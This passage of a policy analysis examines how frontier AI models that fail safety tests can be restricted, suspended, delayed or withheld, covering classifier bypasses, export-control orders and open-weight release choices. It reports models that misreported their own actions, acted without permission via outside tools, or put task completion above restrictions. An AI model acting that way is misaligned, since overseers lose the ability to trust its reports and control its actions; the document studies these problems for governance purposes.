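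Papadatos has the stronger argument in the first months after a release, when many defenders have not yet adapted. This favours caution before the weights are published, when wrongly failing a model may delay it by only a few weeks and further testing can correct the mistake. An ambiguous result, such as one success in ten, is a good reason to run more tests at that stage. Moonshot left eleven days between the hosted release and the weights, and the institutes published their results seven days into that period.

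## When the developer still controls the model: restricting, repairing or withdrawing it

If a hosted model does badly in a test, its developer can change it or switch it off for every user at once. A government with practical power over the developer can therefore match the remedy to the danger. The options below run from mildest to strongest, with rough times drawn mostly from cases in 2026.

| Remedy | When it fits | How fast it works | What it leaves undone |
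|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger safeguards and a retest | Somebody has found a way round the existing ones | Days to weeks | The model keeps the capability, and there may be other ways round |
| Limits on some functions | The danger lies in one field, such as hacking | Hours with an existing filter, weeks with a new one | Legitimate users in that field lose out |
| Access for vetted users only | Defenders need a capability that is too dangerous for general use | At once for a new model, longer for one already on sale | Vetted users can misuse the model or lose control of their accounts |
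| Delayed release | Tests before release find a serious fault | At once | The developer can still use the model in-house |
| Suspension | A released model may be dangerous and officials need time to find out | Hours | Users lose the service, and earlier outputs remain in circulation |
| Permanent withdrawal | The developer cannot repair the fault | Hours | The same, and any stolen copies still work |

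### Stronger safeguards and narrower functions

Developers of hosted models rely heavily on classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers during a conversation and block those that look dangerous. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains how the company set the cyber classifiers on Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026. The classifiers block clearly harmful requests, such as one to build a chain of exploits. They also block ambiguous ones, such as a request to find vulnerabilities, because both attackers and defenders make them. Finally, they block a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless. A wider margin stops more attacks but also turns away more ordinary programmers. Fable 5's margin was much wider than at any earlier Anthropic launch.

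Because of the margin, some ways round the safeguards matter far more than others. A minor bypass (or "jailbreak") unlocks only requests that were probably harmless anyway. A universal one unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviour. Anthropic is drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, based on four criteria:

- how far the bypass takes a user beyond what existing tools can do
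- how many different attack tasks it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn the result into an attack
- how easily other people could find the technique

A regulator could use such a scale to choose between a repair and a suspension. The regulator should do the scoring itself, because a developer has a commercial reason to prefer a low score.

After a repair, evaluators need to test the safeguards again. Even a high blocking rate can leave a model exposed, because attackers can repeat their attempts. Anthropic reported that a new classifier stopped one known bypass of Fable 5 in over 99% of cases. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is about 63%. That figure is pessimistic for Fable 5, because Anthropic says the few answers that got through were not detailed enough to help an attacker. The developer of a hosted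 model can also notice a user who repeatedly triggers the classifier and close the account. A retest should therefore check how quickly the developer reacts to repeated attempts and whether testers can find a new bypass.

A developer can also disable most of a model's functions in one field and leave the rest available. OpenAI did this with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, after rating it "Critical" for cyber risk. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber functions. People can still use the model for writing, accounting or medical research. But the capability is still in the weights, so a bypass could restore it, and the model may refuse requests from a hospital's security team as well as from attackers.

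### Access for vetted users only

Anthropic offered its Mythos Preview model only to vetted users. In June 2026 it released a successor in two versions, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted organisations in Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity programme.

A government can also ask for this arrangement. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that on 26 June a second American developer released its newest models first to a "small group of trusted partners" at the government's request and gave officials the partners' names. The law firm does not name the developer, but Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that the government had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6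 in this way. The developer called the limited release a short-term step towards a wider one within weeks.

A model limited to vetted organisations can still be misused, because a trusted company may have a careless employee or a stolen password. Organisations left off the list cannot use the model, and foreign ones are most likely to be left off if the developer's own government approves the names.

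### Delayed release

In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, The Wall Street Journal). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was worse than its predecessor in two respects. It was not always honest with users about what it had done, and it continued with tasks without asking permission, sometimes turning to outside tools when that might be unsafe.

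Both faults concern controllability. If a law required testing only for whether a model can help with weapons or cyberattacks, those tests would have missed both faults, even though a model that exceeds its instructions may be dangerous whoever is using it.

OpenAI released a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, seven weeks after the cancellation. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company said that the model was more efficient and that its slides and spreadsheets followed users' directions more closely. A regulator that had asked for the delay would instead need to compare both versions' scores for deception and for acting without permission. OpenAI had also paused training of its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting off their internet access.

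Anthropic announced a broader delay on 30 November. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the industry needed to "slow down enough to navigate it safely", though he still thought a complete halt was neither feasible nor desirable. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company has paused the general release of new advanced models. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* reports that it had postponed some launches because the safeguards against misuse were too weak.

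Anthropic also delayed the first stage of its next model's training from November to January. No particular incident prompted the delay, according to an Associated Press report published by WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The company wants the time to make its weights harder to steal and to improve the model's alignment, meaning how well it follows people's intentions and values. It is moving more than 100 employees to safety and security work (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*) and may extend the delay if it is not satisfied in January.

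A six-week delay is substantial by Amodei's account, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Yet Anthropic's shares closed almost 16% higher that day. Other news may have contributed, but investors do not seem to have considered the delay a serious loss.

In all these decisions the company chose the standard, ran the process and judged the result. A company can start a voluntary delay quickly, since nobody has to prove anything to a court, but it can also end the delay when a competitor releases something better. Amodei himself wants a law to block the training or deployment of models past certain capability levels unless safety has improved to match.

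### Suspension: Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

The US government's order against Anthropic is the clearest example of a state forcing a developer to take a released model offline. The government issued it because someone had reportedly found a way around the safeguards. Neither of the two models covered by the order had failed a capability test, and Anthropic already described one of them, Mythos 5, as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities.

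Anthropic released both models on 9 June. In the weeks before, the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and the company's own staff had spent thousands of hours trying to get past Fable 5's safeguards. None had found a universal bypass, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

Researchers at Amazon then reported a narrower one, and their report reached the government. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. An administration official told Mitchell that the government first tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

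On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, requiring it to obtain a licence before supplying either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". He threatened criminal and civil penalties, gave no reason for the restriction and set no end date, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees, including those working in the United States.

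Americans could still legally use both models. But the order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so that night it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed online.

A restriction by country would have been easier to carry out, as OpenAI showed when it blocked users in Italy in 2023. Companies can estimate a user's location from the internet connection, but they can't determine citizenship that way. Before ordering a partial suspension, an official should ask the developer which groups of users it can tell apart.

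On 15 June Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department, and Bloomberg published the letter the next day. On 18 June members of Congress wrote to the department about what they saw as a significant new use of export powers (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). On 23 June a customer with employees in Canada sued. Meanwhile, Anthropic was training a new classifier to block the reported bypass, in consultation with the government.

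The restrictions were first eased on 26 June, when Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 stayed offline. Mythos 5 returned first, despite having fewer safeguards, because the government knew who would be using it.

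CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". On 30 June, 18 days after the order, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for either model, as Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports. Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July.

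The repair's new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine programming, and Fable 5 passes blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. Some users complained within days that Fable 5 had become worse, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint testing.

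### Whether using a hosted model is an export

In his order, Lutnick assumed that a company exports a model when it lets a foreigner use it over the internet. US export controls cover technology as well as goods, and releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the US counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs the controls, can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it a private letter, which lawyers call an "is informed" letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the department has used such letters fairly regularly for chip sales to China, but never one this broad.

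The letter cited two provisions, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other allows a licence requirement where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach certain foreign military intelligence services.

There are several reasons to doubt that these provisions were enough:

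- Somebody who uses a hosted model sends a request and gets an answer, but never receives the weights or the source code.
- In 2009, 2011 and 2014 BIS issued opinions that remote use of cloud software is not an export. Mayer Brown points out that they were still on the bureau's website in June 2026.
- In January the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. Lawmakers would hardly have needed it if BIS already had that power.
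- The provision on military intelligence concerns particular countries, including China and Russia, but the order covered citizens of every foreign country.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* predicts that one of the government's two main replies will rely on distillation, which means training an imitation model on another model's answers. On this argument, if foreign laboratories can copy a model's skills this way, access gradually transfers the technology. The essay counters that the export rules exclude object code, the form of a program that computers run, from deemed exports, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from it. The mere possibility of laborious copying has therefore not been enough in the past to create a deemed export.

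The other reply is that some of a model's answers are controlled technology because they contain information needed to develop or use cyberattack tools. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers this arguable. This reply fits the danger better than the first, since attackers want the model's answers. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole and identified no dangerous category of answers.

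Rozenshtein thought the legal basis plausible, though he wrote before the letter was public. The Harvard essay, written with access to the letter's text, calls the legal basis novel and uncertain. The customer's lawsuit asked a court to cancel the order, but little of the order remained after 30 June, so the dispute may stay unresolved until the government tries such an order again. Other countries can avoid this dispute by stating in their laws that remote access counts as supplying a model, as the European Commission's guidelines do.

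### The evidence and the process

The two sides disagreed about how serious the bypass was. The Amazon researchers had used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to show how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the less capable Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit. If that is right, the reported results added no risk, because people could already do the same things with other models.

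Rozenshtein, citing the former White House AI adviser David Sacks, reports that the government thought that the bypass could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had put its consumer product before safety. RANE's *Anthropic Export Controls Chill U.S. AI Industry* (2026) adds that the White House reportedly worried about China gaining access to Mythos 5. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the order was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model.

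Anthropic's comparison covers only what the researchers obtained, not what a determined attacker might have obtained by developing the same technique. The model behind Fable 5's safeguards had exceptional hacking skills, so the government had good reason to want a quick repair. A worldwide shutdown is harder to justify on the public evidence, and harder still if CAISI really did find even the old safeguards extraordinarily strong.

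Officials say they first asked for a milder step and Anthropic refused. Anthropic's two statements do not mention such a request. In them, the company says the government gave it only verbal evidence and did not detail its concern in the letter. The conditions for lifting the order were also unclear. Mitchell's official said the model had to stay locked until the government had hardened its own national security systems. But Lutnick lifted the order soon after Anthropic built a new classifier, which does nothing to harden those systems.

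Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* recounts that, two days before the order, Amodei had called for mandatory outside testing. The dispute was therefore mostly about procedure. Kessler said that "is informed" letters do not need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. Skipping that review saves time but removes a check on poor evidence and personal grudges. Suspicion about the motive was predictable, because the Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic and the defense secretary publicly celebrated the order.

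Kessler also said that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the June executive order. This gives the voluntary review programme some force but does little to reassure companies that cooperate, since Anthropic let the government test Fable 5 before release and still lost access to its own product three days after launch.

An agency with a clear legal power could act just as fast and avoid much of this. Its order should state what the testers found, what the developer must change, which test will show that the change worked, and when the order expires unless the agency renews it. Sensitive details can go in a confidential annex.

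### What withdrawal cannot undo

None of these cases ended with the permanent withdrawal of a released model. OpenAI abandoned GPT-6.1 Astra before its public release, and Fable 5 returned to service. The EU can order permanent withdrawal, which makes sense when the developer cannot reduce a severe risk enough by other means. It takes no longer than a suspension because the developer turns off the same servers, but it affects only what the developer controls.

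Switching off the hosted version of a model does not affect a stolen copy of the weights, which is as hard to control as an open-weight model. If the developer keeps the weights, someone could still steal them after the model is withdrawn. An order to withdraw a very dangerous model should therefore cover how the developer stores the weights, who can access them and whether to delete them.

Withdrawing a model also doesn't stop people from using answers they have already saved. An attacker who obtained a working exploit before the withdrawal still has it, and anyone who saved enough answers can continue using them to train an imitation model. Anthropic has often accused foreign laboratories, including DeepSeek, of copying its models' skills by systematically questioning them. An imitation usually captures only part of the original's ability, but it may lack the original's safeguards.

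The developer's records can show how much damage of this kind is likely. Anthropic kept Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate bypasses. An agency that suspends a model should immediately order the developer to preserve such records, since the developer could otherwise delete them on its normal schedule before the legal dispute is resolved.

The developer may also keep using the model in-house. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic employees told Axios in November that some new models might never reach the public. Keeping future frontier models inside the laboratories was one option under discussion. Anthropic told Axios that this would not remove the risk, and the Hugging Face break-in, in which OpenAI's internal model played a part, supports that view. Anthropic now plans to wait 14 days before using a new model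 to help develop its successors. Amodei proposes a legal minimum wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days for significantly more powerful models. A withdrawal order that mentions only customers would leave the developer free to use the model to develop successors immediately.

An order that restricts staff can have the opposite fault. Rozenshtein warned that barring Anthropic's foreign employees might exclude some of the researchers who could fix the problem. The order did not cover citizens or permanent residents, and many foreign-born staff are one or the other. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) therefore overstates the effect when it claims that such a ban locks out most of the American laboratories' engineers because up to 70% of technical staff are foreign-born. But losing even a few specialists could slow a repair.

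Finally, withdrawal harms people who used the model for good purposes. More than a hundred technology and security executives asked Lutnick to lift the order, writing that it had "taken the best models away from defenders", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*. Customers abroad also worried that Washington could do it again. A company that lost its model overnight may want a supplier whose models no government can cut off, even if Europeans should not read the order as a deliberate "kill switch" against them, as Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode*.

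Graylin and Rosenwasser think such fears push users towards Chinese open-weight models. They cite the release of GLM-5.2 the day after the order as a response to it, but Z.ai cannot have trained the model in a day, so at most the order influenced the timing and marketing. They also report that Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2% of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, to roughly 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. Nearly all of that rise must have come before the order. The order may still have strengthened the trend, which would matter a good deal for safety, because a user who moves to an open-weight model loses the safeguards that a regulator can make a developer repair.

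Some of the harm to users is avoidable. An agency can leave older and less capable models running, as the Commerce Department did, and restore access for critical users first. Customers can prepare too. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* observes that most AI contracts do not adequately cover the withdrawal of a model by government order, and recommends terms on whether and how quickly the supplier must move the customer to another model.

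## Before weights are published: delaying or changing an open release

The remedies for hosted models stop working once the developer publishes the weights, so a failed test can affect who gets the model only if the result comes before publication.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the earlier version. It could not have done the same with its open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month.

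Some people who download open-weight models modify them. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel count thousands of versions of advanced models on Hugging Face that people have deliberately altered to stop them refusing requests, including hundreds based on gpt-oss.

### The choices before publication

A developer with a worrying test result can still choose among four kinds of release. A government that can enforce its orders against the developer can require one of them. Any other government can only try to persuade the developer.

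| Choice | Who gets the weights | What the developer can still change | When it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the model | Anyone | Nothing in existing copies | Tests without safeguards show no severe danger, or none beyond existing open-weight models |
| Publish a weaker version | Anyone, for the weaker version only | The stronger model | The weaker version lacks the dangerous capability even after further training |
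| Offer hosted access first | Nobody yet | Everything, until publication | The result is ambiguous, or defenders need time |
| Withhold the weights | Nobody | Everything | The danger is severe and no available change removes it |

A weaker version of a model may be smaller or have a particular skill reduced. It can be worse overall and still be good at the task that raised concern, so evaluators need to test the exact files the developer plans to publish, before and after further training.

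Offering hosted access before releasing the weights gives outsiders time to test the model and defenders time to prepare. Z.ai used its two-week delay with GLM-5.3 in August 2026 to carry out security reviews and warn organisations about vulnerabilities in their systems, according to Ding and Anderson's November report for Bloomberg on Chinese releases. Two weeks is enough to fix some urgent flaws but not to replace a hospital's old computers. Testing a hosted model also does not replace testing the weights, and the delay is useful only if the developer is willing to change its plans when it learns of a problem.

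Özcan and colleagues suggest that developers might share some future weights only with verified users for approved purposes. That would let a hospital or university run a model on its own machines. But Meta tried something similar with LLaMA in 2023, and the files were public within a week. For a very dangerous model, sharing the weights with many verified users would probably only delay publication.

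### Filtering the training data

The most promising way to make a model safer to publish is to remove material on a dangerous subject from its training data. Fine-tuning can quickly remove trained refusals, but an attacker would have to teach the model a subject it never learned.

Filtering is difficult because developers train on trillions of tokens, mostly from the web, which is too much for people to read. In the *Deep Ignorance* experiments of 2025, researchers from UK AISI, the University of Oxford and EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, used a two-stage filter. A quick search picked out documents containing technical terms associated with biological threats, and a classifier then selected which of those to remove. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, according to Casper and colleagues, but it also removed many harmless documents.

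The researchers trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without filtering, and then tried to restore the missing knowledge. The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. They were over ten times as resistant as models with safeguards added after training. The researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

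This resistance does not come from the cost of computing. The formula used earlier for Kimi K2 gives the size of the largest attack:

6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10⁸) ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

A single data-centre chip doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second would finish this training in about nine hours. A larger model would need proportionally more computation, but still very little compared with its original training. An attacker would find it harder to collect hundreds of millions of tokens of relevant text, roughly the length of 2,000 books, and to know which of it is correct. Filtering therefore protects best against people with little expertise, and less well against a state weapons programme, which may already have the material.

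Users can also get round the filter more easily, without retraining the model. *Deep Ignorance* found that a filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt or through a search tool, so a user who has the right documents can get help understanding them. Evaluators should therefore test a filtered model both alone and with reference material and a search tool, under strict security. A model that passes only the first test may be safe when a user has nothing but the weights, but much less safe when the user also has good reference material.

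Filtering training data has had mixed results. Casper and colleagues note that OpenAI's researchers found one version of it ineffective on gpt-oss, while other experiments greatly reduced models' knowledge of biological risks. Differences between the filters may explain this, but developers seldom publish how much data they removed or how. In studies so far, removing a whole field of science or engineering seems to protect more durably than removing a niche topic. It is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each document, need much stricter filters.

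Hacking may be a harder case for filtering than biology. Programmers need much of the same knowledge as attackers to find and repair faults, so a model without it would be worse at defence. Casper and colleagues treat the effect of filtering on skills that serve both purposes as an open question. A good result in biology is therefore weak evidence that filtering will make a model safe in cybersecurity.

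Timing also limits filtering as a remedy. Developers have to filter the training data before the main training run, and may not learn that the filter failed until the run ends. They might then have to retrain the model from scratch. A government that wants filtered models therefore has to raise the matter months before release. If it waits until a bad test result two weeks before publication, the quickest choices left are to delay, publish something else or withhold the weights.

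### Safeguards meant to survive further training

Developers can also try to protect a model after its main training. With unlearning, they try to erase knowledge of a dangerous subject from the finished weights. In tamper-resistant training, they typically simulate attempts to retrain the model and adjust the weights so that those attempts achieve less. Both methods would suit an official who gets a test result late, because neither requires the developer to repeat the main training.

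Neither method is reliable yet. *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, a 2025 review of the available methods by the UK AI Security Institute, warns that a user can undo current tamper-resistant training in minutes with dozens of training examples. Casper and colleagues add that enough further training on enough data can undo any safeguard, so the practical aim is to make removal require more of both. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge complaints that these methods either weaken useful skills or fail to hold up, but think it is too early to dismiss the methods. That is a good reason to fund the research, but not to publish a dangerous model now.

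A developer can also publish filters alongside the weights. These prevent some accidents and help honest companies that build products on the model, but anyone who wants to misuse it can leave them out. An official should therefore disregard the filters when testing for deliberate misuse.

UK AISI's researchers judged two measures especially important: filtering the training data, and audits in which the evaluator has full access to the model. They presented their ratings as best guesses that new research could change. The institute had also helped run the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, so it was not a neutral judge of filtering. Still, combining the two measures makes sense, because filtering may reduce the danger, and an evaluator who can retrain the model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, can measure how much remains. Without that audit, a developer's statement that it filtered the data is little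 evidence of what the finished model can do.

### DeepSeek's policy of December 2026

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a summary of its policy on systemic risk. The summary set conditions under which the company would keep a model's weights private, but it did not withhold any particular model. The step was notable because DeepSeek had become famous for releasing its models openly.

DeepSeek's policy for releasing model weights covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In each area, DeepSeek assigns a model one of three levels by comparing it with existing models, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). A model with ordinary overall scores can therefore face the strictest rules if it is very good at hacking.

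| Level | Capability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the applicable safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Compare the risk with DeepSeek's red lines, reduce it and get approval from the ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | Get the committee's approval and document a sufficient margin of safety below the red lines |

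A red line is a level of risk that DeepSeek will not accept. For L2 models, the company will consider releasing the weights in stages, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件*. If it can't show a sufficient margin for an L3 model, it can delay the release, substitute another version or limit some of the model's abilities, Inc. Russia reports.

DeepSeek assesses hosted access and published weights separately, so approval to offer a model on its website does not automatically allow it to publish the weights (Exame, *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas*, 2026). According to 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, the company must also test every model it intends to publish in all four areas without the online service's filters. This is the right condition for testing weights, but if DeepSeek left the trained refusals in place and did no further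 training, the tests would still understate what a determined user could do.

Kimi K3 shows how the levels might work. It scored higher than GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench but far lower than the leading American models, so on that test alone it would have been rated L2 for cyber. Under DeepSeek's rules, Moonshot could have published it only after reducing the risk and getting a committee's approval.

The levels also move as other companies release models. A new model scoring slightly below Moonshot's Kimi K3 on this test would be L1 after K3's release, but would have been L2 a month earlier. This is the problem of small increases again. Fixed red lines could stop this drift, because L2 and L3 models have to be compared with them, but it is less clear that they would stop an L1 model. If another company had already published a model beyond DeepSeek's red lines, DeepSeek could publish a slightly weaker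 one after a routine assessment, even if that model also crossed them. That may add little risk, but it means the policy does not guarantee that DeepSeek will never publish a model beyond its own red lines.

The frontier will also be hard to locate, because the public cannot use some of the strongest hosted models. DeepSeek will probably have to rely on other companies' published scores, which may come from different tests.

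### Who checks the margin

DeepSeek judges the margin itself. Its ethics committee has at least seven members from teams such as management, security, law and product, and may invite outside experts when necessary, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*. The required record is internal. DeepSeek says its red lines rest mainly on expert judgement and an emerging international discussion, according to Actualno's *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* (2026). Outsiders cannot work out from this how large a margin is "sufficient".

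A committee of employees may still do honest work, but its members would have to delay a product that their own company wants to release, and 刘 doubts that voluntary commitments will hold when safety conflicts with commercial interests. In September 2025, Chang and Hsiao relayed a South China Morning Post report that DeepSeek had evaluated its models for frontier risks without publishing the results (*DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*). Chinese developers rarely publish such results. Actualno cites a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis in which only 3.6% of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies, or about 31 models, had published safety test results.

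Even so, foreign officials can ask for the written record that DeepSeek's policy commits it to making before it publishes the weights of an L3 model. If the EU's AI Act applies to that model, the Commission could request the record under Article 91. Any government could ask DeepSeek to send an outside evaluator a summary before publishing the weights, with the sensitive details removed. A refusal would be a reason to trust the policy less.

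### Other Chinese releases in autumn 2026

Other Chinese companies had become more cautious before DeepSeek did. According to Ding and Anderson, Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights, Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before release, and Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. These releases followed a Chinese government proposal to restrict exports of AI tools that could attack important targets, so the companies may have been responding to their own government as well as to test results.

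In October the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used a DeepSeek model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries. This makes it harder to treat misuse of open-weight models as hypothetical, though it does not show how much the model helped the hackers or whether they would have failed without it.

Alibaba's decision is the easiest to check, because anyone can see whether the files are available. Its reason is less clear. Ding and Anderson quote no explanation from Alibaba, and a company that sells cloud services has a commercial reason to be the only host of its best model. Alibaba still publishes some models. On 4 December TechNode reported the open release of Qwen4-35B-A3B, whose name indicates about 35 billion parameters, with 3 billion active at a time. If the flagship is much more capable, Alibaba is in effect publishing only a weaker version of it.

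The claims about Hy4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro need more evidence. "Reduced" could mean that the developer filtered the training data, tried to erase a skill after training, or taught the model to refuse. A short test through a chat window might give similar results in all three cases, but a user with the weights could undo trained refusals far more easily than successful filtering. Li Xiaojian, the founder of the Chinese safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing offensive cyber material from training was a good compromise between cost and effect, though no method eliminates the risk. He was speaking about the method in general, so his comment does not establish which method Tencent or Moonshot used.

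An evaluator could settle much of this with a fairly simple experiment. It would run the same hacking tests on the new model and its predecessor, with the same tools and number of attempts, then retrain both and repeat the tests. If the new model scores lower both before and after retraining, the developer has probably removed part of the skill. If a little retraining closes the gap, the developer has mostly hidden it. The evaluator would need the developer's permission to retrain a model available only through a hosted service. Ding and Anderson cite no such test of either model.

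In November, Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety* described Fangcun's independent assessment of DeepSeek 4.1. Fangcun found that the model was much safer than earlier DeepSeek models and close to leading closed models in several respects, but that it sometimes prioritised finishing a task over following its restrictions. Global Times is a state-run newspaper and Fangcun sells safety services, so the praise deserves some caution. Good behaviour in the finished product is also weak evidence of what a skilled user could do with the weights.

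### The case against withholding weights

Withholding a model's weights also prevents many people from examining it. Casper and colleagues note that the publication of DeepSeek R1 let independent researchers study the safety of a nearly frontier model. Li makes a similar argument about Fangcun's work, since outsiders can inspect much less of a closed model. A developer could answer the immediate question of whether a model is dangerous by giving a few trusted evaluators full access without publishing anything. But a few evaluators chosen by the developer will miss things that thousands of researchers might find, and the developer may control what they can publish, as in METR's agreement with OpenAI.

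Withholding weights also reduces competition. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 under a licence that let other companies modify it, host it and sell access to it. Customers could compare prices or keep confidential data on their own machines. If DeepSeek withholds its best models, Inc. Russia expects customers to depend more on its hosted service, while those who need to run a model privately could turn to Alibaba, Moonshot or others. These alternatives also limit the safety benefit of withholding, which lasts only until somebody else publishes a comparable model. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 18 days after Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights. Withholding may give months of protection if the model is well ahead of every open one, but almost none if it only matches them.

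Özcan and colleagues stress that open weights give AI tools to startups, educators and governments that could not otherwise get them. The argument is especially strong for poorer countries. A university there may be unable to afford a hosted American model, and a ministry may not want to depend on one that the US government can cut off, as it did with Fable 5. Open weights also let local researchers adapt a model to languages that large companies neglect.

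How much these countries lose depends on which model the developer withholds. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, its weights take up 1.4 terabytes and need 18 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Most universities in poor countries could not run it themselves and would benefit mainly from cheap hosting by companies competing to serve the same weights. A model that runs on one or two chips may be more useful to them and is usually less dangerous, so publishing a smaller model while withholding the largest could preserve much of the benefit.

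Chinese developers also face political pressure to keep releasing their models openly. The day after Moonshot released Kimi K3, President Xi Jinping urged an AI conference in Shanghai to encourage open source, although he warned about the technology in the same speech. A foreign government is more likely to persuade a Chinese laboratory to delay one dangerous model than to abandon open release.

A government that asks a developer to delay an open release should state which test result prompted the request and what result would end the delay. It should also set a review date, perhaps 60 days later, to check whether defenders have fixed the most exposed systems and whether someone else has already published an equally capable model. In the meantime, the developer could offer hosted access, publish a smaller version that has passed the same tests, and let several outside teams examine the full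 weights. If the danger remains severe and no comparable model is public, the government can ask for a further delay.

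## After weights are published: what can still be restricted

A government cannot recall published weights, but it can still restrict the companies that distribute, run, build on or buy the model, as well as payments to the developer.

| Point of control | Legal tool | Whom it stops | Whom it does not stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download sites | Order to remove the files | People who look for the model in the usual place | People with a copy, and users of foreign sites or file-sharing networks |
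| Cloud providers | Order not to offer or knowingly run the model | Most users without servers of their own | Owners of servers, customers of foreign clouds, and customers who hide what they run |
| Companies that build on the model | Ban on selling products that contain it | Law-abiding companies and their customers | Attackers who use the weights directly |
| Public purchasers | Procurement rules | Agencies and their contractors | Everyone else |
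| Payments to the developer | Sanctions | Paying customers and business partners | People who use the free weights |

### Download sites

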